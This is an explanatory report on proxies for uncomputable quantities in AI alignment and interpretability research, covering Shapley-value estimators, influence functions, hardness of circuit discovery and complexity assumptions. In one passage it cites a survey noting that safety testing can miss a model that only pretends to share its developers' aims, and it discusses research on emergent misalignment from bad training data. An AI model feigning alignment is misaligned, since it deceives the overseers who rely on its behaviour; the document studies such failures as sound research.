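# Proxies for quantities that cannot be computed in AI alignment research

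## What it means to replace an ideal quantity with a computable one

Many of the numbers reported in AI alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, are proxies. A measure is defined as one quantity, the ideal quantity, but nobody can compute it, so researchers compute and report a proxy instead. How useful a proxy is depends on how far it is from the ideal quantity and in which direction, and for some proxies nobody knows the distance or the direction.

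*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a typical example with its score for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Such a model may answer "yellow" when the banana in the picture is plainly another colour, because bananas in its training text are mostly yellow. The score measures how strongly each token, a small chunk of the question or image, moves the answer towards the one the model would give from text alone. It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the tokens, and computing the exact value requires running the model once for every subset of them, which means 2^N runs for N tokens.

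One image can fill more than a thousand tokens, and 2^1000 is about 10^301. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a standard data-centre chip. If each H100 could run the model a thousand times a second (Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues managed about 64 on a less powerful chip), all that computing power would take about a year to settle one question of 59 tokens. Each additional token would double the time.

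So the researchers shrink the image and group neighbouring patches into larger players, which leaves a few dozen. Thirty players would still require a billion runs, or more than six months on their chip. They therefore run 1,500 subsets and fit the values by regression, which takes 23 seconds per question. They then train a small network to predict the result from two runs of the model, which takes 0.13 seconds. On two sets of test questions, the network's scores agree closely with the 1,500-run scores, with correlations of 0.989 and 0.991, but the 1,500-run scores are also a proxy.

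In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that watching a system's behaviour is not enough, because safety training and adversarial testing can miss failures such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Researchers therefore also want to know which part of the input, which training example or which part of the model produced an answer. That depends on what would have happened if things had been different, and there are usually far too many alternatives to test, so researchers use computable scores instead.

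The models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training sets the adjustable numbers in this arithmetic, called weights. The numbers a network computes between input and output are its activations. A component is a part that researchers can change separately, such as a neuron or an attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens). In an intervention, researchers set an internal value and observe what changes. The gradient of an output lists, for each weight or activation, how fast the output changes when only that number changes slightly. A network that acts, such as by playing a game or booking a flight, follows a policy, a rule that assigns actions, or probabilities of actions, to situations.

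### Why an ideal can be out of reach

No algorithm can compute certain ideal quantities. For example, one standard measure of the complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. No program can compute that length for every input, however fast the hardware.

Exact Shapley values are easy to program, but the number of subsets to evaluate doubles with each added player, so the program finishes only when there are few players. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) covers nine sources of training data and evaluates all 512 combinations. A layer of the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model, has 12 attention heads and so 4,096 subsets, which is still manageable. The whole model has 144 heads and so about 2 × 10^43 subsets, which is too many to evaluate.

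A computation can also be impractical without growing this quickly. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrowly bad advice makes it harmful in general. They wanted to know which of 5,900 examples did the most damage. The direct method is to retrain without each example in turn. With 12 random seeds per example, the number they used for each filtering experiment, this would take 70,800 training runs for one small dataset.

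A third obstacle is that the quantity may be undefined for the system of interest. One theory of consciousness proposes integrated information as a measure of how conscious a system is. Calculating it requires the probabilities of the system's next state given only its present state. But a brain's next state also depends on its past, and Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Integrated information theory* that the formula yields no value for brains.

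Other ideals have a definite value only after a researcher makes a modelling choice. Causal abstraction, a test of whether a network runs a proposed algorithm, is the clearest example, because the result depends on which activations the researcher pairs with which variables of the algorithm. The banana score also depends on such a choice, on a smaller scale, since "removing" a token can mean several things. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues tried six methods on the same 100 questions. The mean score was −0.330 when they hid the token from the model's attention and −0.608 when they replaced it with an average token, and both scores are correct under their own definition of removal.

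### Five ways of replacing it

Sampling is the mildest replacement. The researcher evaluates a random selection of cases and estimates the quantity from them. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses such an estimator for the neurons of a network. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions approaches the true value. The remaining error is random and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, so ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many samples.

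Linearising means replacing a curve with its tangent. Influence functions, on which Paulo and colleagues drew, use gradients to predict what retraining would do without actually retraining. This tends to leave systematic error, which keeps its direction and does not average out with more samples. *Approximation and Idealization* (Norton, 2012) gives the simple example of a body falling through a thin medium. Its speed is (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)), where g is the acceleration of gravity, k the friction and t the time. Early in the fall this is nearly gt, but the straight line always lies above the curve. With k at 0.1, it is 5% too high after one second and 58% too high after ten. In a network the curve can bend either way, so nobody knows the direction of the error beforehand. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates matched the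 effects of real changes to the data only weakly.

A third method is to search a restricted set, for example by taking the shortest program that a given compressor can write or the best policy that a training run visits. The direction of the error is then known, because the shortest program found cannot be shorter than the shortest that exists. A proxy that provably errs in only one known direction is a bound. Its distance from the ideal is usually unknown.

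Restriction carries no such guarantee when the ideal is a sum and the researcher drops some of the terms. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) computes the Shapley value of an attention head using only the contributions of single heads and pairs, which make up 78 of the 4,095 non-empty groups of heads in a GPT-2 layer. This introduces a systematic error whose direction depends on what the larger groups would have added. *llmSHAP* (2025) similarly reports that using a sliding window over a language model's input features speeds up the calculation but loses some of the Shapley value's formal guarantees.

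Training a model to stand in for the calculation, as with the two-run network above, gives the largest speedup. Its errors are also mostly systematic. It repeats the same error when given the same input, and it can pick up any bias in the scores it was trained on. It may also do worse on inputs unlike its training data. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues tested for this on a benchmark that their network had never seen, which is where the correlation of 0.989 comes from. But correlation does not detect errors of scale, so a model that doubled every score would still have a correlation of 1.

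Last, a researcher can measure a correlate, a proxy with no proven mathematical link to the ideal, which people trust because they think the two move together. Researchers have to rely on correlates to evaluate sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's activations into features meant to match single concepts, because nobody can observe the true concepts. The available scores "routinely disagree", according to *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), and there is no principled way to choose among them. A correlate's error can be of any size and in either direction, and it can change when conditions change. *proxymate* (2026), which describes a system for checking proxies at Meta, warns that estimates from even a strongly correlated proxy can be systematically biased.

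### When a proxy is an approximation

Barrett and colleagues object to calling all of these proxies approximations, as researchers often do. They argue that A approximates B only if both are well defined and one can put a limit on the largest possible difference between them. For example, general relativity gives a rocket's path most accurately, Newton's theory gives a slightly different path, and physicists can say how large the difference could get. Gross domestic product (GDP) carries some information about living standards but does not approximate them, because no precise formula connects it, even in theory, to any total of individual wellbeing. On this account, measures of integrated information in brains are like GDP, because the quantity they stand in for has no value, so no one can limit how far they differ from it.

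Barrett and colleagues also count estimates of transfer entropy, a measure of how much one signal helps to predict another, as approximations, because these estimates provably converge on the true value as data accumulate. An approximation is therefore a proxy with either a proven limit on its distance from the ideal quantity or a proof that it converges to that quantity. Barrett and colleagues use "proxy" only for correlates. The wider use, which includes approximations and bounds, is useful when nobody has yet established whether a number is a correlate, an approximation or a bound.

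The same number can approximate one quantity and be only a correlate of another. Researchers can approximate the transfer entropy between two scalp recordings, but it is only a correlate of the information passing between the brain regions underneath. Similarly, more runs bring the sampled banana score closer to the Shapley values of the grouped game, but those values do not necessarily show that a model failed to look at the picture. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues point out that a high score is appropriate when the question is what colour goes with stop signs.

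Norton uses the terms differently. For him, an approximation is any inexact description of a system, with no proof required, while an idealisation is a second system, real or fictitious, whose properties describe the original inexactly. For a body falling through air, the formula gt is an approximation of its speed, and a body falling in a vacuum is an idealisation. Idealisation is riskier, because the second system may lack the properties one wanted. As a sphere of radius 1 is stretched into an ever longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, about 2.36. Stretched to infinity, it becomes a cylinder, whose ratio is 2. Using the cylinder's ratio for very long ellipsoids therefore gives an answer about 15% too low, and more stretching does not remove the error. Influence functions also involve switching to a second system. Paulo and colleagues start from a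 formula that applies at a global minimum, where no change of weights could reduce the training loss. They trained their network for a single pass through the data, so it seems unlikely to have ended up there.

A proxy can take on more of the ideal's features without getting closer to the ideal. Hammerton and Patra's *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?* discusses cases where this happens. In one, a doctor prescribes one pill for a heart condition and another for the side effects of the first. If only one is in stock, taking it may be a bad idea, because the pills interact. In another, a government adds $1,000 to any retirement contribution of at least $1,000. Paying in $900 earns nothing, however close it is to the ideal sum, because the government's addition jumps from zero to $1,000 at the threshold.

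Interactions cause the same trouble in networks. If a behaviour appears whenever at least two of three components are active, then by symmetry each component deserves a third of the credit. Counting only what each does alone gives each 0, which is off by 1/3. Adding the contributions of pairs gives each 1, a larger error of 2/3, because the pairs overlap and the calculation omits the three-way term that corrects for the overlap. Hammerton and Patra still defend reasoning from similarity where there are grounds for thinking that similarity tracks value, for instance where each feature adds something independently of the rest.

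### Size, sign and order

A proxy can be wrong about the size of a quantity and still be useful. For many purposes a researcher needs only rank agreement, the degree to which a proxy and its ideal put items in the same order. In the comparison of ways to remove a token, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also averaged the scores over the questions that the model got wrong. Hiding tokens from attention gave +0.181, a pull towards the text-only answer, while substituting average tokens gave −0.154, a pull away from it. Although the choice of method changed the sign of the average, it hardly changed the order of the scores, which had a rank correlation of 0.947 across the 100 questions.

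Choosing which training data to remove is one such purpose. One score in Paulo and colleagues is the cosine similarity between two gradients, a number between −1 and 1 that does not estimate the size of the true effect. It ranked the examples nearly as well as a more elaborate influence estimate. Retraining roughly confirmed the ranking. A model trained on all the bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing the fifth of the examples that influence functions ranked highest lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the lowest-ranked fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random fifth barely changed the original rate.

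A proxy can also put items in the wrong order. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that *simulation*, a score for automatically written explanations of a network's features, ranked the features less consistently than chance when researchers repeated the random draw of test material. This error is random, so averaging over many draws should reduce it.

Averaging over more runs does not remove systematic error. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, considers an AI agent whose task fails only if two separate steps both go wrong. Correcting either step prevents the failure, so each looks fully responsible, and their two effects add up to about 2 for a single failure. More reruns would only estimate that 2 more precisely, so fixing the error requires a different proxy. On an artificial system where Shah had set the correct answer in advance, sampled Shapley values divided the blame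 almost equally between the two steps and summed to 0.909, close to the true total of 0.91.

| Ideal quantity | Why it is out of reach | What usually replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of an input | The number of subsets doubles with each added input | Random samples of subsets; a network trained to predict the values |
| Effect of a training example | Each example needs its own retraining, and groups of examples multiply without end | Influence functions and other scores built from gradients |
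| Effect of one component of a network | Too many inputs and combinations to test; the result depends on what the researcher puts in the component's place | Interventions on a sample of inputs; gradients |
| Whether a network runs a proposed algorithm | No definite answer until someone pairs activations with the algorithm's variables | The best pairing within a restricted family, with a sample of interventions as the test |
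| Shortest description of a model or dataset | No algorithm exists | The shortest description that a given method finds, which is a bound |
| Best possible policy | The number of policies explodes with the number of situations | The best policy that training or search finds, whose true performance is a bound on the best possible |
| Integrated information of a brain | The formula has no value for a system whose future depends on more than its present state | Simpler measures of brain activity, which are correlates |

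## What proofs of hardness rule out

When the obvious way of computing something takes too long, there may still be a faster way that nobody has found. Proofs of hardness address this possibility by showing that a fast algorithm for one problem would also give fast algorithms for many others, which people have sought for decades without success. Each proof covers an exactly stated problem, applies only to algorithms that must work on every possible input, and rests on an unproven assumption. One of the most widely used of these assumptions turned out to be false in October 2026.

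### Finding, counting and small parameters

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems with a polynomial-time algorithm. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some setting of the variables makes a formula such as "(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)" true. Checking one setting is quick, but n variables have 2^n settings. 3-SAT is NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. If P ≠ NP, as most theorists believe, 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm. A problem that is both NP-hard and in NP is called NP-complete.

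Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. For example, setting b to true satisfies "(a or b) and (b or c)", and there is a fast way to solve any formula of this kind, with two items in each bracket. This formula has five solutions among its eight possible settings, but counting the solutions of such formulas in general is #P-hard, which means that a fast method for doing so would also give a fast way to count the solutions of every problem in NP.

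Some hard problems become manageable when one number stays small. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, illustrates this with two problems about graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. In vertex cover, the task is to find k points that together touch every line. At least one end of any untouched line must be in the cover, so an algorithm can try both ends and repeat, at most k times. For 10 points out of 1,000, this makes up to 1,024 branches. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) because the rapid growth in running time depends only on k. In clique, the task is to find k points that are all joined to one another, and trying every set of 10 out of 1,000 means checking about 2.6 × 10^23 sets. Clique is W[1]-hard, so if FPT ≠ W[1], no algorithm can limit the rapid growth to k.

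### Hard to compute and hard to approximate

Finding the smallest vertex cover of a graph is NP-hard, but approximating it is easy. One algorithm repeatedly chooses an edge with neither endpoint in the cover and adds both endpoints, until no such edge remains. Every cover must contain at least one endpoint of each chosen edge, so the result is at most twice the smallest size.

Doing much better is impossible if P ≠ NP. Khot and Regev showed in 2008 that guaranteeing a factor of even 1.99 is as hard as the problem in the Unique Games Conjecture. As Aaronson (2026) relays in *Podcast about the Topic*, the conjecture says that when 99% of a system of simple equations can hold at once, even finding a solution that satisfies 1% of them is NP-hard. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) report in *Open No More* that OpenAI proved the conjecture in October 2026. The limit depends on the inputs. For graphs with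 at most three lines per point, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) give a limit of 145/144 in *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book*, so a proof against 1.99 does not carry over to them.

### Searching for circuits

Researchers who study a network's internals often look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they believe produces a given behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard these searches are in multi-layer perceptrons, networks built from successive layers of neurons. Language models contain multi-layer perceptrons, so the results are also relevant to searches for individual neurons in language models.

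A circuit is sufficient if it gives the network's output when researchers remove everything else. It is local if this holds for particular known inputs, and global if it holds for all possible inputs. It is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. A minimal circuit may still be larger than the smallest sufficient circuit in the network.

| Question about a network, for given inputs | Difficulty | When chosen parameters are small |
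|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Still W[1]-hard |
| How many such circuits are there? | #P-complete | Still hard, by the counting version of W[1] |
| Can removing at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | Still W[1]-hard |
| Can copying the activations of at most k neurons from another run reproduce that run's output? | NP-complete | W[2]-hard, which is at least as hard |
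| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a chosen set? | coNP-complete: only a "no" is easy to check | FPT if the chosen set is small |
| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs and not to another? | Polynomial time | |
| Which sufficient circuit contains at least one neuron that it cannot lose? | Polynomial time | |

Finding a sufficient circuit remains hard even when several parameters are small, including the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, its largest weight and the size of the circuit.

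Global circuits are harder still, because even checking a candidate requires a search through all possible inputs. This puts the problem in a class above NP. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why some circuits pass tests on a dataset but fail on other inputs.

The proofs also rule out five kinds of approximation for the smallest sufficient circuit, assuming that NP-hard problems cannot be solved in polynomial time, even with random choices. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. None can guarantee a circuit within whatever percentage of the smallest size is chosen, even if smaller percentages are allowed more computing time. No polynomial-time algorithm can find the smallest circuit on all but a few inputs, or with high probability on every input. Finally, no algorithm can always find the smallest circuit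 and usually run in polynomial time.

Ruling out efficient approximation to within any chosen percentage does not by itself rule out an efficient method for finding a circuit at most twice the smallest size, which is the guarantee that vertex cover has. The proofs also require the circuit to match the output exactly, whereas researchers often settle for one that recovers most of a behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues leave this looser requirement to future work.

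The last row of the table describes a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which is quick to find. Suppose we delete neurons one at a time, in any order, until none are left. The full network gives the right output, so if the empty one does not, some deletion must change the output from right to wrong. The neurons present just before that deletion form the circuit, which fails without the deleted neuron. A binary search through the deletion order finds such a point in about 20 runs for a million neurons.

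The circuit may still contain many useless neurons. Testing neurons one at a time doesn't show whether it does, because removing two can restore an output that removing one destroyed. Conmy and colleagues' 2023 automated method goes through components one at a time and removes each one whose removal barely changes the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this method is suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why its results are often interesting but not minimal. If the circuit it returns is sufficient, that circuit's size is an upper bound on the size of the smallest sufficient circuit.

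### Simpler models and SHAP scores

Hardness also depends on the type of model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares linear models, decision diagrams (a generalisation of decision trees) and multi-layer perceptrons. One problem it covers is finding the smallest number of input features that must change to reverse a model's decision. This is easy for linear models, where one changes the features with the largest effect first, and for decision diagrams, but it is NP-complete for multi-layer perceptrons.

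Some questions are harder to answer for linear models than for decision trees. When only some feature values are known, counting the ways to fill in the rest that give a "yes" is #P-hard for a linear model, while for a decision tree one can add up the branches. Adolfi and colleagues later showed that finding a few input values that fix the output, whatever the others are, is already hard for a network with one hidden layer.

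SHAP scores are Shapley values for a model's input features, with random values standing in for the features left out. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló, Bertossi and Monet, 2023) proves that these scores can be computed in polynomial time for decision trees but are #P-hard to compute for formulas such as "(a and b) or (b and c)". Under widely believed assumptions, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a small percentage error for such formulas, or always tell which of two features has the higher score. The result about comparing features is more worrying for anyone who wants only rank agreement with the true scores.

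A simpler case shows why this is hard. Let f be any formula and z a new variable. When z is true, its score in "f and z" is 0 if no setting satisfies f and positive if at least one does. A method with a guaranteed percentage error could tell these cases apart, and would therefore solve 3-SAT.

A small absolute error is much easier to guarantee. For a model that outputs 0 or 1, about 74,000 random samples are enough to estimate a SHAP score to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of features. Sampling can therefore find the features with large scores, but it may fail to rank features whose scores are close together or close to zero.

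### Whether approximation is a cure

*Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) makes a more general argument. Exact Bayesian inference is NP-hard, and so are many forms of approximate inference. Cognitive scientists who model the mind as performing Bayesian inference usually responded to the first result by saying that the brain only approximates, which does not by itself remove the difficulty. If an approximate method is fast, it must be because its inputs are restricted in some way, and a theory should specify that restriction.

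Approximation sometimes makes an intractable problem manageable, as it does for vertex cover and sampled SHAP scores, but in both cases the approximation has a specific, proven guarantee. Calling a circuit-finding method approximate is therefore not an adequate reply to a hardness proof unless one also gives a guarantee or names the networks on which the method works. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues such guarantees for circuits.

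A common reply is that worst-case proofs may not apply to trained networks. To prove a search NP-hard, one shows how to build a network that encodes an arbitrary instance of a known hard problem, and training may never produce anything like that network. Adolfi and colleagues concede that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence suggests otherwise, because existing methods disagree with one another and often return unfaithful circuits. This is fairly weak evidence, since badly designed methods would give the same results on an easy problem.

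The history of 3-SAT supports the reply. Programs that use conflict-driven clause learning, which records why each failed attempt failed, solve many large formulas that arise in practice. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers can translate the search for a local sufficient circuit into such a formula and use these programs to solve it. But when such a program finishes, it has either a solution or a proof that none exists, whereas a circuit-finding heuristic always returns a circuit, without indicating how much smaller the smallest one is. The heuristic could still succeed on trained networks, but NP-hardness implies that its success would depend on some property of those networks, which researchers would still have to identify.

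### Which assumptions still stand

The NP-hardness results for circuits and for Barceló and colleagues' questions rule out fast algorithms on the assumption that P ≠ NP, which has not been proved. The #P-hardness results rely on the same assumption, because a fast way to count solutions could also be used to tell whether any exist. Ruling out fast randomised approximations of SHAP scores requires the slightly stronger assumption that random choices do not make NP-hard problems easy.

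The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, was that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that refutes it. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) gives the algorithm's running time as roughly 2^(n log log n/√(log n)), up to a constant factor in the exponent. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) describes another such algorithm. Lower bounds that researchers had derived from ETH no longer have that support, although they may still be true.

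Adolfi and colleagues state their results in terms of NP-hardness and W-hardness, so the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) does not directly affect them. But ETH implied FPT ≠ W[1], so its refutation removes one reason to believe that the two classes differ. Molter explains that the refutation makes M[1], a class between FPT and W[1], equal to FPT. It does not settle whether W[1] also equals FPT. Molter still treats FPT ≠ W[1] as the field's standard assumption and uses it to recover many of the bounds that had relied on ETH. After the refutation, Siam (2026) also proved new W[1]-hardness results in *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT*.

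The bounds recovered from FPT ≠ W[1] are sometimes weaker than those from ETH. ETH had implied that finding a clique of k points among n takes a number of steps whose exponent grows in proportion to k, whereas FPT ≠ W[1] would allow n^√k. For 9 points among 1,000, n^k is 10^27 steps, while n^√k is a billion, which a laptop could manage. A proof of W[1]-hardness alone therefore does not show that small cases are infeasible.

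Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose falling back on the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. It rules out solving formulas of length L in 2^(L^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms are not that fast, and many old bounds survive under this hypothesis with slightly smaller exponents.

How far to trust the remaining assumptions is partly a matter of judgement. ETH and two similar conjectures were refuted in October 2026 (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026, *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*). Two years earlier, Gasarch had written that these conjectures lacked the best argument for P ≠ NP, which is that a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would make all of NP easy. FPT ≠ W[1] has a weaker version of that argument, because a fixed-parameter algorithm for clique would give one for every problem in W[1].

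### Subexponential algorithms at the size of a language model

The new 3-SAT algorithms are subexponential, meaning that for every positive c, they run in less than 2^(cn) time once n is large enough, but the required n can be very large. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number far larger than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

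The formula for the running time supports the same conclusion, even with its hidden constant set to 1. The smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 neurons in its perceptron layers. With one variable per neuron and logarithms to base 2, the exponent is about 37,100, slightly worse than trying every subset. The exponent falls to a tenth of n, the number of variables, only when n reaches about 2^20,500.

In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) note that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating circuit search could cause the same problem if every connection needs a variable. A network of n neurons can have on the order of n² connections, and an exponent just below n² is far worse than exhaustive search's exponent of n. Even for 3-SAT itself, Fortnow and Gasarch expect that no version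 of the algorithm will ever beat clause learning in practice.

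## Shapley values: dividing an output among its inputs

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley introduced a rule for dividing a joint result among the players in games where they form coalitions. Since 2001, researchers have also used it to explain the outputs of machine-learning models. Here, the players are usually the model's input features, such as the entries on a loan application, and the result to divide is the model's output. Data Shapley applies the same rule to training examples.

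The usual estimates of Shapley values are approximations in the strict sense, because they provably converge on the exact values. But the exact values depend on how the researcher defines a feature's absence. Two reasonable definitions can give very different values, and more sampling does not remove the difference.

### The formula and its axioms

The researcher first chooses a value function v, which gives the model's output when only a certain set of features is present. If S is a set without feature i, the feature's marginal contribution to S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in output when i joins. With n features in total and |S| of them in the set, the Shapley value of feature i is a sum over all such sets:

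φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The exclamation mark stands for a factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. If the features arrive in a random order, the fraction with the factorials is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. The Shapley value is therefore a feature's average marginal contribution over all possible orders of arrival.

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, state them roughly as follows:

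- Efficiency: the values add up to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none.
- Symmetry: two features that contribute equally to every set have equal values.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output has a value of zero.
- Linearity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each feature's value is the sum of its values under the two.

Suppose that v = x1 + 2·x1x2 + 4·x2x3, where each x is 1 if that feature is present and 0 if it is absent. Feature 1 adds 1 on its own, features 1 and 2 add another 2 when both are present, and features 2 and 3 add another 4 when both are present. By symmetry and linearity, the Shapley values divide each of these joint amounts equally between the two features, so the exact values for features 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 3 and 2, which add up to the full output of 7.

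The general formula needs the output for all 2^n sets. The problem is #P-hard for many kinds of model, so a general shortcut is unlikely, but some models allow one. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum over sets with a single integral when v is a product of one factor per feature, or a weighted sum of such products. For a survival model with 396,065 features, the method calculated exact values in about five minutes per explanation, or 0.36 seconds when an error of up to one millionth was allowed. No such compact form is known for language models, so researchers have to sample sets instead.

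### Estimating the values by sampling

In permutation sampling, the researcher draws a random order of the features, adds them one at a time and records how much each changes the output. A feature's average change over many orders is an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value, and the typical error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of orders sampled.

In the example, the order 1-2-3 credits the features with 1, 2 and 4. Feature 3 gets the entire bonus for features 2 and 3 because it comes last. Paired sampling also uses the reverse order, 3-2-1, which credits features 1, 2 and 3 with 3, 4 and 0. Averaging the two orders gives 2, 3 and 2, which are the exact Shapley values.

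Any other order, paired with its reverse, would have given the same result. For any two features, each is added second in exactly one of the two orders, so each is credited with their joint bonus once. Averaged over both orders, that is half the bonus, which is its Shapley share. The manual for SHAP, the most popular software for computing these values, already stated that paired permutation sampling is exact when features interact only in pairs. Mayer and Wüthrich proved this after finding no existing proof.

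The guarantee does not hold for three-way interactions. If the presence of all three features adds a further 6, v becomes x1 + 2·x1x2 + 4·x2x3 + 6·x1x2x3, and each feature's exact Shapley value rises by 2.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit in the order 1-2-3 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Credit in the order 3-2-1 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Exact Shapley value | 4 | 5 | 4 |

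The most important feature now ranks last because it is added second in both orders and so never receives any of the bonus of 6. The other two pairs of orders give 2, 6, 5 and 5, 6, 2. The average over all three pairs is exact, so this error is random and more sampling removes it. If pairs of orders disagree, at least three features must interact.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates Shapley values by regression. It draws random sets of features, evaluates v on each and fits an additive model, which gives each feature a coefficient and sums the coefficients of the features in a set to get its prediction. All the coefficients together must add up to the output with every feature minus the output with none. KernelSHAP is most likely to draw very small and very large sets. With ten features, it is 70 times as likely to draw a particular set of one feature as a particular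 set of five.

If the regression used every set, its coefficients would be the exact Shapley values, even if the additive model fitted badly. In the first example, the fitted model predicts 3 for feature 2 alone, where the true output is 0, and its predictions for the six incomplete sets are each wrong by between 1 and 3. Its coefficients are still the exact Shapley values of 2, 3 and 2. With a random sample of sets, the coefficients are estimates, and Mayer and Wüthrich proved that their error also shrinks with the square root of the sample size. They also derived a formula for the size of the error, which was already accurate at 256 samples in a test with four features.

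Neither KernelSHAP nor permutation sampling is always better. In a ten-feature test by Mayer and Wüthrich, a pair of orders gave a more precise estimate than a pair of sets but took ten times as many evaluations, so KernelSHAP was more precise for the same number of evaluations. Permutation sampling does better when the features fall into groups that do not interact with one another, because a single order gives each group its correct total. In one five-feature game, where the first two features interacted only with each other, one pair of orders gave the exact values for both, while KernelSHAP was off by 0.044 on the first feature after 100 paired samples.

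### How accurate the estimators are

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler et al., 2026) explains more generally why pairing works. Any value function is the sum of an even part, which is the same for a set and its complement (all the features not in the set), and an odd part, which has opposite signs for the two. The even part contributes nothing to any Shapley value. Evaluating each set together with its complement lets the regression separate the two parts.

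Their estimator, OddSHAP, fits only the odd part. It first trains an ensemble of decision trees on the sampled sets to find the interactions that matter most, then runs a regression that includes them. They compared it with ten other estimators on games whose exact values they could compute. For two neural networks with 14 and 16 players, they evaluated every set. For the other six games, they used tree models, which have fast exact algorithms. The table gives the root mean squared error after roughly 100 evaluations per player. The models' outputs are on different scales, so errors are comparable only within a column.

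| Estimator | Text classifier, 14 tokens | Image classifier, 16 patches | Tree model, 30 features | Tree model, 101 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.025 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 1.6 |
| LeverageSHAP, an improved KernelSHAP | 0.0088 | 0.0059 | 0.0057 | 0.87 |
| RegressionMSR, a tree model with a correction for its errors | 0.0056 | 0.0032 | 0.017 | 0.75 |
| FFD-RD, which ignores interactions of five or more features | 0.040 | 0.023 | 0.0008 | – |
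| OddSHAP | 0.0068 | 0.0036 | 0.0020 | 0.36 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank over the eight games, but RegressionMSR was slightly more accurate on both neural networks. FFD-RD had the smallest error on the 30-feature tree model but one of the largest on the text classifier. Fumagalli and colleagues attribute this to interactions among five or more features, which are negligible in the tree models but strong in the networks. Exact values are easiest to get for tree models, so an estimator can do very well on tests with known answers and badly on the systems alignment researchers care about.

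Pairing does not always help either. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that it never increases KernelSHAP's error in the long run, but they gave the paired version twice as many evaluations. Li, Yu and Low (2026) hold the number of evaluations fixed in *Adalina*. For the family of unbiased estimators they study, pairing reduces the error whenever v never changes sign, but can increase it when v takes both positive and negative values.

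Li and colleagues' own algorithm, Adalina, uses the fact that adding a constant to v leaves every Shapley value unchanged but affects how noisy the estimates are. It estimates the best constant while it samples, and its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of players. They tested it on twelve datasets with up to 3,072 features. Adalina did consistently well on related measures such as the Banzhaf value, which weights sets differently, but for the Shapley value an unbiased version of KernelSHAP was sometimes significantly better.

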